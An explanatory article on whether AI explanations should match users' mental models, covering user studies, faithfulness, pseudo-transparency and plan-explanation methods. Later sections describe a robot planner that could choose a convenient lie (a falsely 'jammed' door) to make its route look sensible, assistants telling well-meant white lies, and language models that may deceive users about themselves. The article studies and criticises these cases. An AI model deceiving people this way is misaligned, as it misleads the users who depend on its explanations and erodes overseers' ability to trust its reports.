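# Should AI explanations align with users' mental models? The arguments, the user studies and the critique of pseudo-transparency

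## Mental models, explanations and what it means to align them

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of artificial intelligence understandable to people. Its explanations include charts of the factors behind a credit decision, highlighted patches on a medical scan, and paragraphs of reasons from a chatbot. Researchers disagree about what an explanation should do for its reader. On one influential view, an explanation succeeds when it brings the user's mental model closer to the way the system actually reaches its outputs. A mental model is the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict and interpret what it does. Mental-model alignment is agreement between this picture and the system, and it has little to do with the separate problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

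Critics object that many explanations create pseudo-transparency, meaning that they make a system seem understandable without giving the user a more accurate picture of it.

Mistaken mental models can cause practical harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits software files for the user) cannot read files on a standard "ignore" list. If that belief is false, the programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing.

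### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think by running models of the world in their heads. An engineer with a "small-scale model" of a bridge in mind can judge whether the bridge will bear a train without building it and sending a train across. A model has to work in the same way as its object "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", but it need not look like it. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of several frequencies to track the water level at a given place. Craik added that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. So a user's mental model can be good without being a copy of the system, and how good it is depends on what the user wants to predict.

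Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on mental models. As Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) describe it in *Reasoning about possibilities*, people who hear a description construct a model of each possibility it allows, then accept the conclusions that hold in all of them. Their quick, intuitive models include what is true in each possibility but leave out what is false, which leads to predictable mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. When also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most participants in one experiment concluded that she is looking at the television. That doesn't follow, because the half about Mark may be the true one, and then Jane could be kneeling by the fire and looking elsewhere. People make such errors with great confidence, so a person's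 certainty about a mental model is weak evidence that the model is right.

The term "mental model" entered the study of machines largely through work in the early 1980s. Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched experienced users think aloud while they did arithmetic on pocket calculators. They cleared calculators that did not need clearing, often pressing the key several times, and confused one calculator's rules with another's. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable, partly superstitious and usually not technically accurate. People keep them because they work well enough. Always pressing "clear", for example, is safe on every calculator and saves the user from having to remember which ones need it.

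Norman also introduced a notation for four things that are easily confused. The machine is the target system, t. Its designers and teachers have a conceptual model of it, C(t), which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, M(t). A researcher who studies the user has only a reconstruction of that mental model, C(M(t)). Mental-model alignment is a relation between M(t) and t, but nobody can inspect M(t) directly, so every study depends on how the researcher reconstructs it. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies and found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. They list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting among the methods in use, and note that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so two studies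 that both report "better mental models" may have measured different things.

### Using a system and knowing how it works

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional mental models from structural ones. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a thing, while someone with a structural model also knows how and why it works. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, gives an old but clear example of users of a university computer system. Many of them printed files by typing two long, nearly meaningless strings from memory, changing only the file name. They had no idea what the strings did, but the method worked until the task changed or something went wrong. Someone who knows the components and how they affect one another can "run" the model mentally to try out an action before taking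 it, and can work out what to do in a case no one has taught them.

The National Academies report reserves the term "mental model" for knowledge of how the system works, while Kulesza and colleagues also count functional knowledge as a mental model. Liao and Vaughan (2023) follow the broader usage in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*. They write that documentation of what a system can and cannot do mainly supports functional understanding, while explanations of how it works mainly support structural understanding. Most of the dispute about explanations concerns structural knowledge.

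### An example: the lender's system

A hypothetical example can illustrate the remaining terms. A lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse personal loans. The system bases its decisions on the applicant's postcode and debt ratio, which is the share of available credit the applicant has already used. It does not use income, but the loan officer who works with it every day believes that income determines the decisions.

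The officer knows how to enter an application, how to read the result and where to send an appeal, so their functional knowledge is excellent, but their structural knowledge is wrong. When a well-paid applicant has credit cards close to their limits, the officer expects an approval and the system refuses. The error often stays hidden because this lender's high-earning customers tend to leave more of their credit unused, and in those cases income and debt ratio lead to the same decision.

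Debt ratio is a realistic choice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses it, and that borrowers can improve theirs by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. To anticipate this trick, an officer would need to know that the lender's system relies on debt ratio rather than income.

### Kinds of explanation

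Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the system has given its output. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. For a refused applicant, it might give debt ratio a large score, postcode a smaller one and income zero. For images, the scores often take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Each map applies only to one image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

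A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have altered the output. For example, a loan applicant might be told that they would have received the loan if their debt ratio had been ten points lower. People reason in a similar way. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, someone who asks whether a patient would have survived without a treatment holds two models in mind, the actual case and a minimally altered one, and compares their outcomes.

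Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added two more kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text the model writes before its answer. A self-explanation is the model's account of why it gave an answer, usually in reply to a question. If the lender's system were a language model, the trace would be the steps it wrote before "refuse", and the self-explanation would be its reply when the officer asked why.

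### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the system's output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In the loan case, "Refused because of debt ratio and postcode" is faithful, but the officer may find it hard to believe because an address seems an odd reason to turn someone down. The officer will accept "Refused because income was too low" at once, even though it is false.

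The problem arises in practice when developers train a system to explain in words. Lipton discusses a project in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to describe the strategy behind them. The developers trained the second model to match human players' explanations, so its descriptions could sound sensible without reflecting the first model's decisions at all. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where officials have credited decisions to virtues such as "leadership" and these explanations have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

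Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and Kulesza and colleagues separate two dimensions of it. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. They varied both in explanations of a music recommender that chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a song's features. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the actual trees. The least sound showed a single tree with one question, which the researchers had trained to imitate all 100. For the loan officer, "debt ratio counted against this applicant" is sound but incomplete. An explanation that lists debt ratio, postcode and income covers everything that matters, but one part of it is unsound.

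### Measuring what an explanation changed

One way to find out whether an explanation has improved a mental model is to ask the user to predict the system. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, considered prediction tasks promising for this purpose when researchers combine them with interviews afterwards. The usual score is simulation accuracy, the share of cases in which the user correctly predicts the output. For n cases,

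S = (1/n) × (number of cases in which the user's prediction equals the system's output).

Before any explanation, the loan officer predicts 6 of 10 decisions correctly, so S = 0.6. The four errors involve applicants whose income and debt ratio suggest opposite decisions. A good explanation shows that debt ratio and postcode determine the outcome, and the officer then predicts 9 of 10 correctly, so S = 0.9. The officer still gets one applicant wrong because they underestimated how much the postcode counts.

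One weakness of the measure is that tossing a coin would get about half of such yes-or-no decisions right. The measure also differs from what Lipton calls simulatability, which requires a system simple enough for a person to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The officer can score 9 out of 10 without doing any of the system's arithmetic.

Felt understanding is how well users say they understand the system, as opposed to how well they do on a test. Suppose the lender had instead installed a neat panel headed "financial profile", with income at the top. The officer finds this explanation familiar and is reassured. Felt understanding rises from 50 to 85 out of 100, but simulation accuracy stays at 6 out of 10. This is pseudo-transparency, yet the panel would look like a success in a satisfaction survey.

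Predicting a system's decisions is also different from appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A loan officer could predict every decision and still not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

"Pseudo-transparency" is an umbrella term for several lines of criticism that use different names. Lipton warns that when developers tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people, the explanations can end up misleading them. Liao and Vaughan report a different complaint, which scholars of technology and society call "seeing without knowing": an organisation may disclose accurate information that users cannot interpret or act on, and so give them a false sense of power. Some of these scholars add that organisations can use disclosure to hide information or shift responsibility onto users. The loan officer could be equally wrong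 after reading a false summary or a thousand lines of accurate figures, but the first problem calls for a more faithful explanation method and the second for better communication.

### Three ways to close the gap

When the officer's picture and the lender's system disagree, the lender can try to change the officer's beliefs, the explanation or the system.

Correcting the beliefs means leaving the system as it is and using the explanation to teach the officer that income does not count. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, consider it vital that a user's mental model match how the system actually works, because users rely on that model to predict the system's behavior and decide how to use it. Teaching may be slow, since Liao and Vaughan, who want explanations to correct flawed mental models, note that people often keep an established one even when they are aware of contrary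 evidence. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study in which users of a system that predicted office workers' availability often fitted contradictory evidence into their existing mental models.

Fitting an explanation to a user's beliefs requires some knowledge of the user. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes the user's mental model from a "user model", the computer's representation of what the user thinks. Designers of tutoring software have used such representations to tailor lessons to a learner. In the loan case, a modest version would start with the debt ratio and express it as money owed, because the officer already thinks in terms of household finances. The content would stay true, and only the selection and wording would change. Liao and Vaughan describe a method of this kind that learned the recipient's preferences and selected reasons accordingly. The selected explanations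 were easier to process and helped people detect the system's errors. In the extreme case, the explanation would cite income simply because the officer expects to read about income. It would then match the officer's mental model without bringing that model any closer to how the system works.

The lender can also change the system so that it works more the way people think it does. It might drop the postcode, which the officer would struggle to justify to an applicant, or make income count after all. It might choose a simpler design from the start. Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, but cautions against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason. If the lender rebuilt its system around income, the officer would predict its decisions better without having learned anything. But if income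 is a worse guide to repayment than debt ratio, the lender would make more bad loans.

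## The view that explanations should correct the user's mental model

On this view, an explanation should correct the user's mental model when it is wrong, because people act on their mental models. A loan officer who believes that income decides every application will advise a refused applicant to send proof of a pay rise. Wrong mental models lead people to misuse a system and to trust it at the wrong times. Here, the applicant gathers documents that cannot change the decision, and the officer attributes the refusal to a glitch. An explanation changes neither the system nor the case, so it can only work by changing the user's mental model. It therefore succeeds when it moves that model closer to how the system actually makes decisions. The argument also assumes that people with more accurate mental models make better decisions, which only experiments can test.

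Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) came to this view in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* because explanations had disappointed them. Explanations were supposed to let people inspect the logic behind a prediction and notice when it was unfair or nonsensical. But the researchers knew of no experiment in which explanations had made people's decisions more accurate, except by making people defer to a system that was better at the task than they were. They suspected a basic mismatch between the explanations and people's mental models.

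The mismatch is likely to be worst where a system has found new patterns instead of copying a human skill. Most people can see why an insult would count towards labelling a comment "toxic". They have much weaker intuitions about which words give away a fake hotel review, so highlighting those words doesn't help them much. For such tasks, Lai and colleagues propose tutorials that teach users the system's counter-intuitive patterns before they start work. They also propose interactive explanations, in which users edit an input and see how the prediction responds. For example, a loan officer could raise an applicant's income, see no change in the prediction, then lower the debt ratio and see the refusal become an approval. However, Lai and colleagues also recommend research on changing explanations and systems to suit human mental models, so that users don't have to do all the adjusting.

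### What users add to an explanation

To correct a mental model, an explainer has to know what people will conclude from an explanation, which can differ from its content. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, study this problem using psychological research on how people make sense of one another's actions. People, including many AI experts, tend to treat an AI system as an actor with something like a mind. They then sort what they hear into a few everyday categories, the "folk concepts" of the title.

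Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the categories with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera caused the software to misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump that its sensors had missed, and it left the road. Someone who hears this account thinks that the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at the limit, which is the car's intent. The sign, the camera and the debris are intent causes, because they shaped what the car "believed". The bump is an external cause, because it affected the outcome without changing what the car "believed". The listener also has a contrast case in mind, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

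Many explanation methods supply only some of these components, and users invent the rest. Suppose a system classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights the word "Mexican". The highlighting gives an intent cause but no intent or contrast case. One reader may compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" and conclude that the system responds to countries. Another may compare it with "Best fish I've ever had!" and conclude that it responds to types of food. The highlighting fits both conclusions, but the two readers will make different predictions about the next review.

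Users can form a false mental model in this way even if the explanation is accurate. In another of the paper's examples, a system classifies a photograph of a cat as showing a carnivore, and an explanation correctly reports that the system detected whiskers. The user naturally assumes that it detected the cat's whiskers. But it mistook blades of grass for whiskers, so the user will wrongly predict its output for the next photograph with similar grass and no whiskers.

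Jacovi and colleagues define an effective explanation as a process that leads the user to a coherent mental model, one that further examples of the system's behavior do not contradict. A contradiction along the way does not mean the explanation has failed, since the user can revise the model and try again. Explanation is therefore an exchange with several rounds.

Their definition does not require the mental model to be correct. They doubt that an explanation can be both completely faithful and readable, and they note that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness. They suggest setting a limit on the effort put into finding contradictions and treating a mental model as correct enough if none are found. How much such a search proves depends on which cases it includes. For example, a search that left out well-paid applicants with high debt ratios would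 find nothing to contradict the loan officer's income theory.

### The rationalization trap

Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that an explanation of a language model must be faithful and complete, and must take the user's mental model into account by checking what the user knows and helping them adapt. Otherwise, users may rationalize, making up reasons for the system's behavior that seem sensible but are not the real ones. The risk is especially high with language because everyone has a strong, largely unconscious mental model of it. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also hold that language models learn only the form of language and not its meaning, but their argument needs only the weaker premise that people and systems process language differently.

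They set out the possible results as a decision tree. It applies equally well to the lender's system.

In the first branches, the explanation is faithful. If the officer already knows that debt ratio and postcode decide the outcome, the explanation matches the officer's mental model, and the officer keeps that model and has a truthful understanding of the system. If the officer instead believes that income decides it, the explanation clashes with that belief, and the result depends on whether the officer is willing to adapt. A willing officer drops the belief and also reaches a truthful understanding. Sevastjanova and El-Assady put newcomers with no expectations in this group.

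An officer who is unwilling to revise a false belief falls into the trap even though the explanation is faithful. The officer may decide, "They must be using debt ratio as a sign of low income," and so keep the belief with a new reason to hold it. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest that such users may distrust the system or the explanation, or interpret what they see using what they already know.

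The remaining branches concern unfaithful explanations. If the explanation wrongly cites the applicant's time in their current job, an officer who accepts this and changes their mental model gains a new false belief, which Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider a dangerous outcome. A sceptical officer who keeps their mental model avoids the false belief but learns nothing about the system, and may be less inclined to trust a good explanation later.

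Their discussion of unfaithful explanations leaves out an important case, in which the explanation confirms a mistake the user has already made. The lender's reassuring "financial profile" panel, with income at the top, is an example. The officer can accept it without changing any belief, and it contains no surprises that might prompt scepticism, so this kind of unfaithful explanation is probably the hardest to notice.

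People often do not know whether an explanation is faithful, and nearly all explanations are incomplete. Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that complete ones are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce. An incomplete explanation may lead to partial understanding, to rationalization or to no change in the user's mental model, and nobody can tell in advance which. Users can't tell afterwards either, because a rationalization feels like knowledge to them. Sevastjanova and El-Assady therefore recommend occasionally asking users verification questions and changing the type of explanation if the answers are wrong. They also suggest building explanations up in small steps. The tree of outcomes is a thought experiment and does not indicate how often each one occurs.

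If explanations have to be incomplete, the explainer needs a way to decide what to leave out.

### Model reconciliation

Researchers in automated planning have answered this question precisely. A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal, such as a robot's route through a building. Its model of the task lists the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each available action. Earlier explanations of plans relied on this model alone. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this a "soliloquy" because the human often has a different model. They proposed that an explanation should be a set of changes to the human's model.

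Let R be the robot's model and H the human's model of the robot. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. If a plan does not work in a model, its cost there is infinite. The robot has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model:

C(π, R) = C*(R).

The human is puzzled because the plan does not look optimal in H. A complete explanation is a set of changes E that produces an updated model H′ = H + E in which

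C(π, H′) = C*(H′).

The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to the human's model that leaves the human unable to think of a better plan than the robot's. To find it, a search program starts from the human's model and tries changes one at a time, each bringing the model closer to the robot's. It stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal.

This hypothetical example uses a setting similar to one in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024). After an earthquake, a robot has to get from the entrance of a building to a storeroom. A human commander outside follows its progress on the original floor plan, which shows four routes. Two go through the west door and then along either the north corridor (4 minutes) or the south corridor (6 minutes). The others go through the east wing (9 minutes) and the basement (12 minutes).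 The robot has found that the west door opens normally, but that rubble blocks both corridors behind it and water fills the basement, so it takes the east wing. The commander believes that all four routes are open and wonders why the robot is making a detour.

| What the robot reports | Best route in the commander's model | Is the detour optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North corridor, 4 minutes | No |
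| Rubble in the north corridor | South corridor, 6 minutes | No |
| Rubble in the south corridor | North corridor, 4 minutes | No |
| Rubble in both corridors | East wing, 9 minutes | Yes |
| Rubble in both corridors and a flooded basement | East wing, 9 minutes | Yes |

Neither report of rubble is enough on its own, so the minimally complete explanation includes both. It leaves out the basement because that route would have been slower than the detour anyway.

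Chakraborti and colleagues compare this selectiveness to doctors giving patients less detail than they give colleagues, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's. It can also make explanations much shorter. In four test problems about stacking blocks, the human's model differed from the planner's in ten places, but the minimal explanations contained only two or three changes. In a set of delivery problems, however, the models differed in five places and the minimal explanations contained four or five changes. Finding the smallest set of changes can also be slow. For one block problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

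There may also be several smallest sets. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some of them more than others, even though they are equivalent in theory. People do seem to find the general approach natural. In a study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, most participants who had to justify a plan with as little information as possible produced minimally complete explanations.

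The method requires the robot to know what the human believes. Chakraborti and colleagues unrealistically assumed that the human's model was available in the same format as the robot's, and that the human could work out optimal plans as well as the planner. An outside observer has only a reconstruction of someone's mental model, as Norman's notation shows. Sreedharan and colleagues describe ways to work with uncertain models or learn from users' feedback, but they write that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how well people reason. If the robot wrongly assumed that the commander knew about the rubble in the south corridor, it would report only the north corridor, and the commander would still be puzzled.

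The human may also have information that the system lacks. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a decision-support program that helps a commander plan the response to a fire. In one example, the commander asks why the plan includes extra steps to notify a fire chief. RADAR replies that its model requires notifying the chief before sending out large engines or rescuers. The commander accepts this requirement for rescuers but rejects it for engines, so RADAR updates its model and makes a new plan. The commander now understands the original plan without agreeing with it. Likewise, a loan officer could learn exactly how the lender's system uses postcodes and still think it shouldn't use them. The argument for correction requires users to know the system's assumptions, not to share them.

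### Why reconciliation is not enough

A minimal explanation corrects only the beliefs that make one plan look wrong. The commander still thinks the basement is dry. If the ceiling of the east wing later collapses, the commander will wrongly expect the robot to go through the basement.

Sometimes a minimal explanation stops justifying even the plan it explains once the human learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The human knows none of this and can't see why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Later the human learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. Since the human still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, Fetch's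 plan now seems to lack a step, even though it works.

To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest explanation that no further true information can undo. For Fetch it has two parts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. Such an explanation is sometimes longer and often takes longer to find. The guarantee also applies only to the plan being explained. In the earthquake example, the two reports of rubble already form a monotonic explanation, because news of the flooded basement would not make the detour look worse, but the commander still has a false belief about the basement.

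A defender of minimal explanations can reply, following Craik, that a mental model need only be good enough for its purpose. This reply is fair if the commander wants to understand one detour. It is weaker if the commander has to supervise the robot all day, because the explanation should then cover the situations that are likely to come up, which the formal definition ignores.

A more serious problem is that a false statement can reconcile the two models as well as a true one. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescuer whose roundabout route puzzles a teammate. A truthful explanation would have to list every pile of rubble on the direct routes. A false claim that a particular door is blocked would be quicker and would still make the route look sensible. Similarly, if the robot in the example above falsely reports that the west door is jammed, the commander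 rules out both corridors, and the detour becomes optimal in the commander's model. This lie requires only one change to the model instead of two, so a program that looked only for the shortest successful explanation would choose it. The commander would even predict the robot's route correctly, but the lie might cause harm later, for example if someone were trapped in a room just behind the west door and the commander told the medics that they could not get in.

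Such lies could be well meant. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that knows its user well and tells white lies to get them to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people recruited online whether this kind of behavior was acceptable. Each participant imagined one of three situations: 49 had a human teammate, 48 had a robot teammate, and 50 judged a robot dealing with a human. Participants leaned towards approving of the white lie, and about 60 per cent approved when it was told to a robot. Fewer approved when the teammate was likely to find out, unless that teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios in the survey, which included other kinds of manipulation, most people were either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. The participants were reacting to an imagined rescue, so their answers are weak evidence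 of how people would feel about a real system that had lied to them.

The two authors also compare robots with doctors, who have long deceived patients for the patients' own good. Placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust is likely to fade as the deception becomes widely known. Trust in robots could fade in the same way, since a commander who discovers one convenient lie has reason to doubt every later explanation.

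The natural reply is to add truth as a separate condition. Chakraborti and colleagues included it in their original 2017 definition, which requires every change to the human's model to agree with the robot's own model and so rules out the story about the west door. They noted that without this restriction the planner could deceive people. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a planner searching for a lie has many more possible changes to consider, so telling the truth may be easier for a computer. The reply succeeds, but it also shows that reconciliation cannot define a good explanation by itself, because a plan can make sense to someone for false reasons.

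The truth condition can mean that an explanation must be true of the world or that it must be faithful to the system's reasoning. In the same survey, participants considered a third explanation of the roundabout route, a general statement that the left and right parts of the building did not connect in the upper part of the map. This was true, but the rescuer had not thought of it when choosing the route. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to it, and support was higher still when a robot was involved. Such an explanation may be good enough for a teammate who wants to know the way through the building, but not for someone who wants to predict the robot. The argument for correction is about the system's actual reasoning, so it depends on the second sense of truth.

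Omissions are harder to judge. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal explanation could be called a lie by omission, because it may rely on the listener's remaining false beliefs to stay short. But every usable explanation leaves something out, so banning omissions would rule out explanation altogether. A more practical rule would forbid only those likely to mislead the user in later decisions.

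A planner has an explicit model, so a program can check each statement in an explanation against it. A neural network has no readable list of assumptions, so researchers must find out what produced an output before they can apply the truth condition. Jacovi and colleagues turned to coherence because they doubted that anyone could do this completely. Checking for coherence can still expose false claims if the tests are varied enough. Trips to the storeroom would never expose the claim about the west door, but a task in the room behind that door would.

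### Agentic interpretability

A language model can also correct a user's mental model through conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself. They contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, which open a system up and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, the language model builds a mental model of the user over several turns of conversation and uses it to help the user build a better mental model of the language model. It also offers clarifications and suggests what to explore next without being asked.

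The picture of the user can be as simple as a note that they said they knew nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an organized record of what they have understood and where they are confused. Without one, the language model has to either guess what the user needs or explain everything at length. Planning researchers face the same problem when they need the human's model to choose a short explanation. Kim and colleagues propose that the system learn what the user knows by talking to them.

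Kim and colleagues see human understanding as valuable in itself, beyond its use in a particular task, because they worry that people will fall further behind the systems they use. They imagine, for example, a chess tutor based on a program that plays better than any human. If a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, the tutor would choose puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and use them to introduce a strategic concept that no human has a word for. In earlier research, grandmasters learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, but not through conversation. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) have built a related but more modest system, a chat assistant that passes users' questions about a language model to specialized analysis tools and explains the results.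 Its answers come from those tools, not from the studied model's account of itself.

That difference matters because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, language models have little insight into why they perform well or badly. They compare the models to native speakers who produce fluent sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. A model may handle long documents poorly without being able to warn anyone. A model that teaches patiently and has a detailed picture of the user could therefore teach a mistaken account of itself very effectively. Kim and colleagues hope that the user and the model can discover the truth together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and both examining what the model does.

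The proposal also depends on a cooperative system. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they urged researchers to use this period to catch up. For high-stakes safety work they recommend inspective methods, because a conversation may miss important behavior and a deceptive model may mislead the user. A system that knows what a person believes can also more easily choose a falsehood the person will accept. A robot that knows the commander's floor plan, for example, can pick the most convenient lie. As a partial safeguard, Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question the model while altering its internal workings, a method they compare to awake brain surgery. A false account would then have to stay consistent with the changes the researchers could observe.

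Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, so every conversation takes a different course and results are hard to reproduce. Where possible, Kim and colleagues would use a prediction test. Suppose a language model that rates answers tends to prefer flowery language. After a conversation about its preferences, the user would predict its ratings of new answers, and the researchers would score how accurate those predictions were (the user's simulation accuracy).

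Some concepts have no answer key. For these, Kim and colleagues would measure success at a task, such as whether the chess player's rating goes up. A higher rating would show that the player had learned something about chess, but the player might still misunderstand how the program chooses its moves.

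## The view that explanations should fit what the user already believes

Some researchers judge explanations by how well they suit their recipients, because a true explanation can still fail if the recipient cannot follow it or refuses to accept it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. The fit depends on who the recipient is, what they want from the system and the circumstances, so a loan officer, a refused applicant and a regulator may need different explanations of the same refusal. The version published in 2026 keeps this definition and calls for objective measures of fit, which do not yet exist.

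"Fit" can mean that an explanation starts from what the user believes and supplies what is missing, or that it simply agrees with the user. One of the works that Martens and colleagues cite for their definition supports the first reading. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, argue that a decision support system (DSS) should bring the user's mental model closer to the model inside the software. In their experiment, users' mental models moved in that direction when the software told them both how much better their decisions could be and how to correct them. Either kind of feedback alone had little effect. Users who learned more also rated the software more highly, so people can come to accept a system by learning how it works.

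### How people explain things to one another

The best case for fitting explanations to users' beliefs comes from research on everyday explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and found that AI researchers had mostly ignored this work and relied on their own intuitions. Miller and two colleagues had called this "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge which explanations help everyone else.

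People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A loan officer may ask why the lender's system refused one applicant but approved her neighbour, who earns the same salary. If the two applicants differ only in their debt ratios, the answer is the debt ratio. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) point out in *Explainable AI* that such an answer requires only the difference between the two cases, so the explainer does not need to know every cause.

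People also explain an event by selecting a few of its causes. Miller describes a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, that contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Explainers tend to pick unusual causes, which is why faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, even though oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one. Extra details can also mislead people. Miller reports an experiment in which participants predicted a student's grades from the hours the student spent studying. When they also received irrelevant facts about the student, their predictions became less extreme, apparently because they assumed the facts must matter. Similarly, if an explanation of a loan decision lists many features, people might give too little weight to the one that decided it.

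People more readily accept explanations that agree with what they already believe, and they often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. Miller concludes that a system meant to win people's trust should give simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs at least as much weight as likelihood.

Martens and colleagues use an invented case to show what can happen when an explanation does not fit the user's beliefs. A credit officer receives the 20 most important features behind each prediction, scored by SHAP, a common feature-attribution method. The officer does not know what the scores mean and believes that income is the only reason for a refusal, and so ignores a system that would have substantially improved the lender's decisions. The case combines two problems, since a shorter list would be easier to read but would not change the officer's mind about income.

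Experimental evidence indicates that people often resist good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation. When their first choice was wrong and the system was right, participants with experience of AI switched only 47 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. These figures do not show whether participants kept the wrong choice because of a clash with their beliefs.

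However, Miller's review does not support matching users' beliefs for its own sake. In one experiment it describes, participants explaining why a man called George had assaulted someone in a school fight chose causes they thought the listener did not know. Miller also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which include not saying what you believe to be false and not saying more than necessary. Citing income to the loan officer would break the first rule and tell the officer nothing new.

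### Seven ways an explanation can go wrong

Martens and colleagues list seven root causes of bad explanations, with examples from credit scoring. Some have little to do with the user's beliefs. An explanation may be irrelevant, for instance when it lists every available feature even though most had no effect on the decision. It may be unnecessary, like a list of 100 features for an applicant who only needed to know that another $200 of income would have been enough. An unstable explanation changes when someone runs the same method again on the same case, and a revealing one exposes private or proprietary information, such as the lender's income threshold.

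The other three causes are unfaithful, incoherent and cherry-picked explanations, and they show how far fit can serve as a standard.

Martens and colleagues' example of an unfaithful explanation cites "employment stability", which the system does not use. Telling the loan officer that income decided a refusal when it did not would be just as unfaithful, but it would fit the officer's mental model.

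An explanation is incoherent if it is too complex for the user, contains inconsistent elements, or conflicts with the user's mental model without making clear why. For example, "Refused because of debt ratio" conflicts with the officer's belief about income without explaining the conflict. A better explanation would add that the system ignores income, and that high earners usually get approved because they tend to leave more of their credit unused. The officer would then see why the old belief seemed right. On this reading, an explanation may contradict the user's beliefs as long as it explains the contradiction, which brings the view close to the argument for correcting mental models.

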